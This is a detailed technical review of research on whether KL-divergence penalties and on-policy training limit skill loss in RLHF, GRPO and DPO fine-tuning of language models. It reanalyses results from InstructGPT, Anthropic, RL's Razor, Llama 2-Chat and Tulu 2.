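Showing that size protects skills requires comparing large and small models at the same KL. Bai and colleagues plot benchmark scores against model size, and reward against √KL, but not benchmark scores against KL. Their reward curves for different sizes are roughly parallel, so a given increase in √KL came with about the same gain in reward at each size. This doesn't show that the small models ended training at the same KL as the large ones.

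The KL curves also seem to come from different runs than the benchmark results. They belong to experiments on how easily a policy exploits its reward model, which limited replies to 32 tokens, compared with 128 elsewhere. KL per response grows with length, so KL values from those experiments can't be applied to the benchmarked models.

Small models may move further from the reference policy during training. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same reward model and found that the 6B policy had the lower KL after the same number of steps. If Anthropic's runs behaved the same way, its small models may have lost skills partly because they had moved further. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. Anthropic's results don't separate the effect of model size from the effect of distance.

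Bai and colleagues raise two other possibilities. Nearly all of their feedback data came from conversations with 52B models. Small models write different replies, so the preference model had to score text unlike its training data, and small policies may have been trained on unreliable scores. Bai and colleagues also found small models harder to train stably, and they cut short some of the runs in their KL plots for that reason.

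The other possibility is the format of the multiple-choice tests. The prompt listed the possible answers, which raised the scores of large models and lowered those of small ones. RLHF may have improved the large models' ability to use such a list, in which case part of their gain has little to do with science or commonsense. TriviaQA, where the large models did not gain, offers no list to choose from. (Neither does Lambada, where they did, so this can't be the whole story.)

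Model size can't explain why Anthropic's results differ from OpenAI's. GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model, and it still lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2 under plain PPO. The choice of tests may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's biggest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, and Anthropic's tests didn't include SQuADv2, DROP or any translation. On HellaSwag, which both companies used, GPT-3 lost only about three percentage points. Anthropic might have found losses in its 52B model if it had tested French translation.

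The stage before RL might also explain the difference. Context distillation trained the 52B model to respond without a prompt as it would with one, which should disturb it much less than 16 epochs of training on contractors' answers. But OpenAI's PPO policy started from a gentler SFT run than that, and at 1.3B its losses seem to have come later, during RL. The choice of tests therefore looks like a better explanation than the missing SFT stage, though the two papers differ in too many ways to be sure.

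### What happens when the penalty is removed

If large models need almost no penalty, removing it should do no harm. Later researchers have tried this, but mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, below Anthropic's boundary.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation…*, trained Meta's LLaMA 7B with PPO to follow general instructions. They used LoRA, so only about 0.2% of the weights could change. Other language models compared the answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm, an open-source toolkit for RLHF research, with an OpenAI model's answers. The SFT model won 37.0% of these comparisons. PPO raised this to 48.2% without a KL penalty, and to 46.7% or 47.5% with one, depending on the KL estimator.

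They also measured KL over the whole vocabulary. By step 180, the run without a penalty had moved about six times as far from the reference policy as the run with the standard penalty, but still won 47% to 49% of comparisons. Win rates were best at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer, and fell at larger distances. Reward stopped following √KL at about 0.16 nats per token. Sun and colleagues explored the region around that value with a run that rewarded the policy for increasing KL.

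Win rate is close to what PPO was training for, so it says little about other skills. Factual accuracy was further from the target. Sun and colleagues asked the models for short biographies of 183 people and checked each individual claim:

| LLaMA 7B model | Correct claims | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| PPO on all weights, with penalty | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
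| PPO with LoRA, with penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

Accuracy was one point lower without the penalty than with it. The much larger drop, of about five points, occurred in a model that was trained with a penalty but could change all its weights. AlpacaFarm's developers had trained that model with different settings, so the two drops aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty, which would have shown whether LoRA was limiting the model's changes in place of the penalty. Their result therefore supports dropping the penalty only when something else restricts changes to the weights.

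Accuracy also fell partly because the biographies got longer. Multiplying the columns suggests that the SFT model made about 8 correct claims per biography, while the all-weights PPO model made about 13, and twice as many false claims as the SFT model. The PPO model had become more likely to make claims its knowledge didn't support, but it hadn't obviously forgotten facts.

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty raised the model's average over five tests from 59.87% to 60.27%. When they instead used their own method, which divides a fixed amount of reward for each problem among its correct answers, removing the penalty lowered the average from 66.53% to 65.65%.

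Four of the five tests are maths, the skill the training targeted. The gain on one year's AIME, a competition with 30 problems, and the loss on the next year's are each the size of a single problem. The fifth test, olympiad physics, is the closest to an outside skill, and its score fell slightly both times, by 0.9 and 0.5 points. With one training run per setting, differences this small could easily be chance. The penalty was also small before it was removed, with a coefficient of 0.001, the same as Anthropic's, and rewards of 0 or 1.

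For tests further from the target, *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025) is more useful. It describes RL on maths problems at several KL coefficients, followed by tests on MMLU's college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Averaging the three subjects gives:

| Model | Before RL | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 43.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.3% | 62.0% | 66.1% |

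The weaker penalty gave better scores on subjects not covered in training. If the penalty were protecting those scores, weakening it should have lowered them. But there was no loss here to prevent, and some of the gain probably came from better answer formatting. With its usual chat template, the original Qwen model averaged only 13.6% on these questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read, and RL on maths problems would have taught it to give readable ones.

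How the penalty was implemented mattered about as much as its strength. The usual GRPO code adds Schulman's estimate of KL directly to the training loss. The estimate is correct on average, but the resulting updates are those of a forward KL penalty, computed token by token on the policy's own samples. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored 44.2% on the science questions with this version and 52.9% with one that penalises reverse KL. Papers that report the same KL coefficient can therefore be applying different penalties.

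The study included runs with a KL coefficient of zero but scored them only on maths, where smaller coefficients generally did better. The study also tested asynchronous training, which saves time by learning from answers that an older version of the policy wrote. Runs without a penalty became unstable in this setting, but a correctly implemented penalty with a coefficient of just 0.005 stabilised them.

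*Retaining by Doing* combines a KL penalty of zero with tests well outside the target, which is uncommon among these studies. Its models lost very little with or without the penalty, except when Llama trained on IFEval. This is good support for dropping the penalty in RL with checkable answers, even in models smaller than those Anthropic considered safe. It is weaker support for ignoring KL divergence itself, because RL that learns from the policy's own samples tends to stay close to its starting point even without a penalty.

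## The view that KL divergence predicts how much is forgotten

RL on a model's own answers tends to keep the model close to where it started and do little damage to its other skills. In *RL's Razor*, released in September 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued that staying close is what protects those skills. The paper proposes an "empirical forgetting law" in which the amount a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the initial model, measured on the new task, and hardly at all on the training method. The law concerns the divergence itself, whereas OpenAI's failed attempt to restore skills with a larger KL penalty tested a training setting. If the law carried over to RLHF, an engineer could use the KL divergence measured during training to estimate how far benchmark scores would fall.

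### SFT and RL on the same tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on three new tasks: maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained some models by SFT and others by RL, with the same prompts. RL used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For SFT on maths, they asked DeepSeek R1 for up to 16 solutions per problem and kept one that reached the right final answer. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers in the same way.

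They then tested the models on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and Winogrande, a test of commonsense reading. Learning rates and batch sizes affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two. With RL, accuracy on the new task rose while the other scores hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy, but the other scores fell a lot. The fall was worst in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in the other scores.

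### How closely the losses follow KL

Finding out what determines the losses required hundreds of runs trained to convergence, which takes a lot of compute with language models. The researchers therefore built a toy task called ParityMNIST, in which a small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They pretrained the network on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell.

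The losses from SFT and RL fell on a single curve when plotted against forward KL on the digits. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models (R² = 0.71).

The second R² still leaves large prediction errors. After a fit, the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − R²) times the original standard deviation, or 20% of it in the toy setting and 54% in the language models. If the language models' losses had a standard deviation of 5 points, predictions from KL would typically miss by about 2.7 points. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the residuals to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, noting that they average zero. But this is true of any ordinary least-squares curve with a constant term, so it is not evidence about what causes the residuals.

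In the toy setting they also tried other measures of how much the network had changed:

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
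| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted measure uses old-task inputs to find the parameters that affect the old task's outputs, and gives those parameters more weight. It was still a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL computed on the new task alone.

Reverse KL, the usual RLHF penalty, predicted forgetting less well than forward KL in the toy setting of *RL's Razor*. The gap is probably small for a network with ten possible outputs, but it could be larger for language models, which have far more rare answers to lose. The two directions differ most on such answers. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions while continuing RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B past its best checkpoint. Validation scores fell, and a reverse KL penalty was not enough to make training both stable and productive. Forward KL rose much higher than reverse KL, which *ARMOR* attributes to the policy discarding useful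 lines of reasoning. *RL's Razor* compares the two directions only in the toy setting, so it is still unclear how well reverse KL predicts forgetting in language models.

### Choosing the nearest correct answers

A correlation doesn't show that reducing KL would reduce forgetting. To test whether it would, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the answers used in SFT while keeping them all correct.

Suppose the initial network, when shown an even digit, gives each even answer a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer 0.02, so it is right 90% of the time. It could reach 100% accuracy by dropping the odd answers and giving each even answer 0.2, which is a reverse KL of −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats. It could also get there by answering 0 every time, which is a reverse KL of −log 0.18, or 1.71 nats. The two policies are equally accurate, but the second has a KL 16 times as large. One of the SFT runs used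 labels of this second kind, with 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

The "oracle" version of SFT, trained on labels drawn from the nearest perfect policy for each image, forgot less than RL did. (The paper defines nearness by forward KL, but the figures above use reverse KL because forward KL is infinite for every perfect policy in the example.) SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. So in the toy setting, forgetting depends more on the network's final distribution than on the algorithm used to train it.

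This is the best evidence in the paper that distance causes forgetting, and it comes from a three-layer network.

### Why RL stays close

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might keep it close to the initial model. It trains on the model's own samples, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task, using two more methods. One samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. The other, SimPO, trains on both right and wrong answers from other models, and it behaved like SFT. RL therefore seems to stay close to the initial model because it trains on the model's own samples.

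They also give a theorem that policy gradient training converges to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting point in reverse KL. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, keeping only its correct answers produces a new distribution at a reverse KL of −log p, and no other always-correct distribution is closer. Each policy gradient step moves the policy towards the filtered version of its current distribution.

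The result depends on strong assumptions. The set of responses must be finite, every reward must be 0 or 1, and each step must fit its target exactly or with errors that add up to a finite total. The available policies must also form an exponential family, meaning that their log probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. Two of the assumptions also conflict if taken literally, because every policy must give some probability to every response, but some policy must never be wrong. The result makes sense as a statement about a limit that training approaches.

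The formula −log p also implies that RL has to move a model further when its initial success rate is lower. A model that already solves 30% of problems needs a KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats to solve them all, and one that solves 1% needs at least 4.6. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, ran a toy experiment with the same two datasets, but pretrained their network only on clothing. GRPO on the parity task then reduced its clothing accuracy from 88.7% to 16.7%. This shows that RL does not in itself prevent forgetting, but it need not contradict the forgetting law, because a network that has to learn a task from nothing may move much further.

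### On-policy data and several modes

In October 2025, a month after *RL's Razor*, Chen and colleagues reported the same gap between SFT and RL in *Retaining by Doing*, with a different explanation. They compare the trained policy with an ideal policy that has both the old skills and the new one. SFT minimises forward KL from the ideal policy to the trained one, and RL minimises reverse KL. (These are distances to a target, whereas the RLHF penalty measures distance from the starting point.)

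The textbook view is that reverse KL causes more forgetting than forward KL, because it lets a policy settle on one cluster of good answers, or mode, and abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve, the results matched the textbook view. In learning the new mode, the policy lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. When the policy had two curves, reverse KL moved the second to the new target and left the first largely unchanged, while under forward KL the policy lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old mode. They think real language models resemble the two-curve case. When they placed the target further away, the policy began to forget under reverse KL too.

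*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when the old and new modes are far apart, training with reverse KL disturbs the old mode by only an exponentially small amount, provided that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour. A reward for maths or pleasant conversation does not ensure that the target includes French translation.

Chen and colleagues also tested the forgetting law on their two smaller models. In each cell below, the first number is the average drop in points on tasks that were not trained on, and the second is forward KL on the new task.

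| Model and new task | SFT on own answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
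| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

(Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.) GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL lost less in four of the six rows. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6.

The correlation over all 18 runs is 0.52. It is low partly because Countdown produces enormous KL values, and taking the logarithm of KL raises it to 0.62. But much of the correlation comes from the contrast between GRPO and the other methods. Among the 12 SFT runs it is only 0.37, which could easily be chance. KL is useful here for separating a method that causes little forgetting from one that causes more, but it ranks the methods that cause more forgetting poorly. The same contrast may explain some of the strength of any fit that pools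 SFT with RL, including the one behind the 0.71.

The first SFT column is also hard to reconcile with the oracle argument. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model and kept the correct ones. By the reasoning in *RL's Razor*, these answers are a sample from the nearest correct distribution and should have been about the safest data available, yet the models forgot heavily. In most rows, the large KL values suggest that two epochs on a small sample at a high learning rate moved the model well past the distribution the sample came from, which would explain the forgetting. Qwen on MMLU, with a KL of 3.0, doesn't fit this explanation.

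When Chen and colleagues drew a new set of samples from the current model at the start of each epoch, SFT on those samples caused little or no forgetting and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT.

In on-policy training, however, the order in which a policy generates its own data can make it forget, at least within the domain it is learning. Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from an RL run and used them for SFT twice, once in the order RL had produced them and once shuffled. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths, training in the original order left the model 7.9 points below its best earlier performance, averaged over problems, compared with 3.6 points for the shuffled data.

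### Later tests on larger models and other tasks

The most direct attempt to repeat the KL result comes from Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to absorb new facts, either from invented news stories or from biomedical documents, with several fine-tuning methods and no RL. They then correlated per-token KL on the new material with losses on two benchmarks:

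| Model and documents | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six models. With a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so none of these is much evidence on its own. The results don't look like a law linking KL divergence to forgetting, but they don't rule one out.

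A more useful result from the same experiments is that the skills that fell most were the ones the models had gained in post-training. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen's MATH score dropped from 49.9 to 24.5 and its IFEval score from 80.7 to 65.8, while its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, dropped only from 30.3 to 28.4. Across seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.98 for Llama and 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-3B, but only 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. KL gives one number per model, so it can't predict which skills will decline.

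Averaging forgetting over benchmarks can hide serious damage. Kumar and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-VL, which reads images as well as text, on one new domain at a time, at sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The average over their benchmarks stayed flat because science and reasoning scores improved, but scores on single benchmarks collapsed. A test of counting objects in pictures lost as much as 67% of its original score. Every existing method they tried, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on at least one benchmark. A model like this would look safe in any plot of average forgetting against KL. Their four text-only models forgot little, so the collapse may be specific to models with vision or to the unfamiliar tasks those models learned.

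For larger text models, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) again finds more forgetting with SFT than with RL, using Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. The exception is GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, where the Qwen SFT model beat the RL models. Both SFT models learned from answers written by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model, whose usual outputs differ more from Qwen3-32B's, forgot much more broadly, which supports the idea that distant training data does more harm. At these sizes, *RL's Razor* has only SFT runs. Its runs with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off between learning chemistry and keeping old skills at every size.

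### New-task KL and old-task KL

There is a mathematical guarantee that links KL to lost skills, but it needs KL on the old task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive it in this form for a test scored from 0 to 1:

change in average score ≤ √(K/2)

Here K is the forward KL per response from the old policy to the new one, on the old task's prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves a looser bound with reverse KL, also on held-out prompts. The guarantee based on K is very weak at the KL values common in RLHF. It ensures a loss of no more than 5 points only when K is below 0.005 nats, and at 2 nats it doesn't rule out losing the entire score.

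The forgetting law uses KL on the new task as a proxy for KL on the old tasks, because nobody can list all of a language model's old tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that this proxy works only when the new task is close enough to the old ones. They trained vision-language models by RL on a sequence of recent datasets, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models forgot earlier tasks as they learned later ones. GRPO's usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, slowed learning and didn't prevent the forgetting.

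*RL's Razor* offers some evidence for the substitution. In the toy setting, training steps that produced a larger KL change on digits also tended to move the weights in a direction that lowered clothing accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is unclear, and mention interference between internal representations and limited capacity as possibilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) later assumes the relation between KL and forgetting in a proof about another training method. A DPO study, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), shows the risk of relying on that relation, because it found capability losses in a model that had moved less than 0.1 nats per token on the one task where KL was measured.

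### Pollanen's correlation of −0.91

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) trained three 7B models with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. For LLaMA-2-7B, it found a much stronger correlation, −0.91, between the DPO preference margin and performance on logic. This resembles the forgetting law, but it relates performance to the preference margin rather than to KL divergence.

The margin, which DPO tries to increase, is how strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer in a pair over the rejected one. Pollanen did not measure KL. Logic performance is the average difference in log probability between right and wrong answers to two syllogisms and one ordering question. Llama's score was negative, meaning it favoured the wrong answers, and changed so little that Pollanen calls it frozen. The correlation therefore describes the direction of small changes in that score. For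 Mistral-7B, the same correlation was +0.27.

The β sweep can't substitute for measured KL either, because we can't tell from β which models moved furthest from the reference policy. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to change. The usual reading, as in *TPO* (2024), is that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy. Both can be right at different stages of training, because a larger β also makes DPO's early gradients larger, and these runs lasted only 200 steps.

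His experiment illustrates why β is a poor description of a trained model. Mistral trained at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29 on the logic questions over five seeds. When he trained it first at 0.02 and then at 0.01, it averaged −0.12. The two-stage training had twice as many steps, which may fully explain the difference, but the two models would look identical in a paper that reported only the final β.

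### From checkable answers to learned rewards

The language models in *RL's Razor* learned from rewards of 0 or 1. Many different answers to a maths problem earn a 1, so many policies can get a perfect score, and RL can settle on the one closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. Once every sampled answer is correct, the rewards are all equal and GRPO stops updating the policy.

A learned reward model gives nearly every answer a slightly different score. Without a penalty, the best policy therefore puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. If that answer has 200 tokens and the reference policy gives them an average log probability of −0.5, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is 100 nats. RLHF runs stop long before they reach this policy, so the theorem's conclusion that RL finds a nearby perfect policy doesn't apply to them, though the relation between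 distance and forgetting may.

That relation is largely untested with learned rewards. The closest thing to a test is in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which fine-tunes models further after RLHF and plots their safety and helpfulness rewards against per-token KL from the model at the start of that fine-tuning. Both rewards decline as KL grows, and helpfulness nearly collapses at around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats for a 200-token answer. But the plots again show reward rather than benchmark scores, and they measure the loss of skills that RLHF had just taught.

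InstructGPT is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the law, because some of its scores fell and others rose at the same KL. Shenfeld and colleagues make no claim about such cases. They leave open whether the relation holds at frontier scale or in more varied kinds of text generation, and they did not study RL on samples from older versions of the policy.

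## Which training stage causes the loss in Llama 2 and Tulu

A KL penalty in the RL stage does not affect skills that a model already lost during SFT. How well KL divergence can explain lost skills therefore depends on how much of the loss happens during RL.

Identifying the stage that causes the loss requires scores after every stage, with each stage starting from the model the previous one produced. Such scores are available for the Tulu models but not for InstructGPT. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, built the Tulu models with openly published training recipes. Tulu 2 starts from Meta's Llama 2, which Meta also trained into a chat version.

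### Llama 2-Chat and its rhymes

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. To make the chat version, it first ran SFT for two epochs on 27,540 example answers. It then collected over a million human comparisons and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. After that, it trained five versions with RLHF, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. Models of every size trained on the 70B model's best answers. Later, it ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling model, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Meta said it used the KL penalty to stabilize training and reduce exploitation of the reward model.

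Meta rescaled the rewards to a standard spread, which makes these KL coefficients easier to interpret than most. At a coefficient of 0.01, one standard deviation of reward offsets the penalty for 100 nats of KL, and at 0.005 it offsets the penalty for 200. As in Anthropic's runs, the length of training therefore probably limited how far the models moved more than the penalty did. Meta trained for 200 to 400 PPO iterations at a low learning rate.

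Meta noticed that V3 was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines in poems, though it judged this by reading the poems and gave no scores. V3 had trained only on answers sampled from V2, so Meta started including the best answers from all earlier versions, and reported that this largely solved the problem. V3 came before PPO and its KL penalty, so neither could have caused this loss. Including earlier answers is a form of replay, similar to the one Shen and colleagues later used in RL.

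*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports benchmark scores from before and after all this training, with Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat tested on the same evaluation suite. The suite includes BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and TydiQA, a set of questions in several languages, each about a passage that contains the answer.

| Test | 7B base / chat | 13B base / chat | 70B base / chat |
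|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.8 / 46.8 | 52.0 / 53.2 | 64.5 / 60.9 |
| GSM8K | 12.0 / 12.0 | 25.0 / 9.0 | 55.5 / 59.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 / 25.6 | 48.9 / 40.3 | 66.0 / 49.0 |
| TydiQA | 51.2 / 22.7 | 56.5 / 32.1 | 62.6 / 44.4 |
| HumanEval, 10 attempts | 26.8 / 24.0 | 32.5 / 33.1 | 60.1 / 52.1 |

The chat models did much worse on BIG-Bench Hard and TydiQA at every size. Grading may account for some of this. The GSM8K grader takes the last number in a response as the answer, so a chat model gets no credit if it adds a closing remark containing another number. That could be why the 13B chat model scored below the 7B one. Ivison and colleagues mention a chat template only for their toxicity test, so the two models may have received different prompts on the other tests.

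Even if the losses are real, the table can't show which training stage caused them. The models in the two columns differ by SFT, several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO, and only PPO is known to have had a KL penalty.

### Splitting the loss in Tulu 2

Tulu 2 starts from the same Llama 2 models but has only two further stages. Ai2 ran SFT on 326,154 examples, then DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of model answers rated by GPT-4. Because the DPO model starts from the SFT model in the table, the total change splits exactly:

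final − base = (SFT − base) + (final − SFT)

For TydiQA at 70B, this is

35.8 − 62.6 = (53.6 − 62.6) + (35.8 − 53.6) = −9.0 − 17.8 = −26.8

So SFT accounts for a third of the loss and DPO for two thirds. The same calculation for the other capability tests gives:

| Tulu 2 70B | Base | SFT | DPO | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.5 | 67.3 | 67.8 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
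| GSM8K | 55.5 | 73.0 | 71.5 | +17.5 | −1.5 | +16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 66.0 | 68.4 | 66.0 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| TydiQA | 62.6 | 53.6 | 35.8 | −9.0 | −17.8 | −26.8 |
| HumanEval, 10 attempts | 60.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | +8.4 | +0.4 | +8.8 |

SFT raised the BIG-Bench Hard score and DPO lowered it by the same amount, so a comparison of only the base and final models would show no change. The 1.5-point loss on GSM8K during DPO may be noise. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems, so the loss would amount to three fewer correct answers.

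The split between SFT and DPO losses varies a lot with model size. On TydiQA, the 7B model lost 4.8 points in SFT and 1.9 in DPO, while the 13B model lost 3.3 and 13.5. DPO accounted for 28% of the total drop at 7B, 80% at 13B and 66% at 70B. The number of points lost in DPO also grew with model size, which is the opposite of the pattern Anthropic reported for RLHF. These are single runs, and they used DPO rather than PPO, but they show that a large model can still lose benchmark performance in preference training.

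Much of the loss doesn't show up in average scores. For the 13B model, DPO raised the average over seven tests from 61.5 to 61.6, while TydiQA fell by 13.5 points. At 7B, the average rose by 1.6 points while BIG-Bench Hard fell by 3.0 and TydiQA by 1.9. At 70B, the average fell by 1.7 points, but without TydiQA it would have risen by about one. The gains came mostly from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges open-ended answers.

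Ivison and colleagues note that neither training set explicitly included multilingual data and that most of the data was English. They suggest that DPO pushed multilingual answers further outside what the model had trained on. Their comparison of SFT datasets supports the idea that the choice of SFT data also affects multilingual performance. The 13B model scored 58.8 on TydiQA after training on an earlier mix, above the base model's 56.5, but only 53.2 after training on the newer mix.

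The loss also depended on the training method. SFT on the newer mix lowered the 70B model's TydiQA score by 9.0 points, but by only 1.7 points when done with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights in compressed form. The QLoRA model also reached only 64.5 on GSM8K, compared with 73.0 for ordinary SFT. Models that changed less seem to have both learned less and lost less, although nobody measured KL in these runs.

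### Why a later penalty cannot repair SFT

If Ai2 had replaced DPO with PPO and a strong enough KL penalty towards the SFT model, training would have left that model almost unchanged, with a TydiQA score close to 53.6. The penalty could have prevented the 17.8-point loss in the last stage, but not the 9.0 points the SFT model had already lost relative to the base model, because it doesn't depend on how the base model behaved.

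It even works slightly against a recovery. Imagine a question that the base model answers correctly 60% of the time and the SFT model 50% of the time. If later training restores the 60% and changes nothing else, the KL from the SFT model is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) = 0.020 nats

and the penalty charges for it. Only the reward can pay for this improvement. A reward model trained on English conversations has little reason to reward a correct answer about a Finnish passage.

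Measuring KL from the base model instead, as OpenAI did in its InstructGPT sweep, could help recover benchmark performance lost during SFT. But it could also undo the 17.5-point gain that Tulu 2 70B made on GSM8K during SFT.

### PPO and DPO from the same SFT model

Tulu 2 used DPO, so its results don't show whether RL would have caused the same losses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the 13B SFT model, using the same preference data for each. That SFT model scored 45.1 for coding, 91.8 for safety and 56.8 on average.

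| Preference data | Coding, DPO / PPO | Safety, DPO / PPO | Average, DPO / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 42.4 / 46.4 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 45.9 / 46.4 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 44.2 / 45.9 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| Nectar | 39.0 / 45.6 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 45.9 / 47.7 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 61.0 / 62.2 |

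DPO lowered the coding score with three of the five datasets, even though the overall average rose with two of these (HH-RLHF and Nectar). PPO never lowered the coding score. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own samples does less damage, since PPO does that and DPO learns from fixed answers. But PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness on average, and it fell below the SFT level with StackExchange and Chatbot Arena. Without KL measurements, the comparison can't show whether the PPO models stayed closer to the SFT model.

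The choice of data had larger effects than the choice of algorithm. Chatbot Arena's volunteers seem to prefer answers that score poorly on safety tests, and training on their votes lowered the safety score by 12 points with PPO and by 24 with DPO. Any reward that follows such votes will push the policy toward those answers, and keeping the KL small only limits how far it moves.

With UltraFeedback, PPO improved the average score in every category or left it level. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 suite has no multilingual test, so these results don't show whether PPO harms multilingual ability, the skill that DPO had damaged most in Tulu 2.

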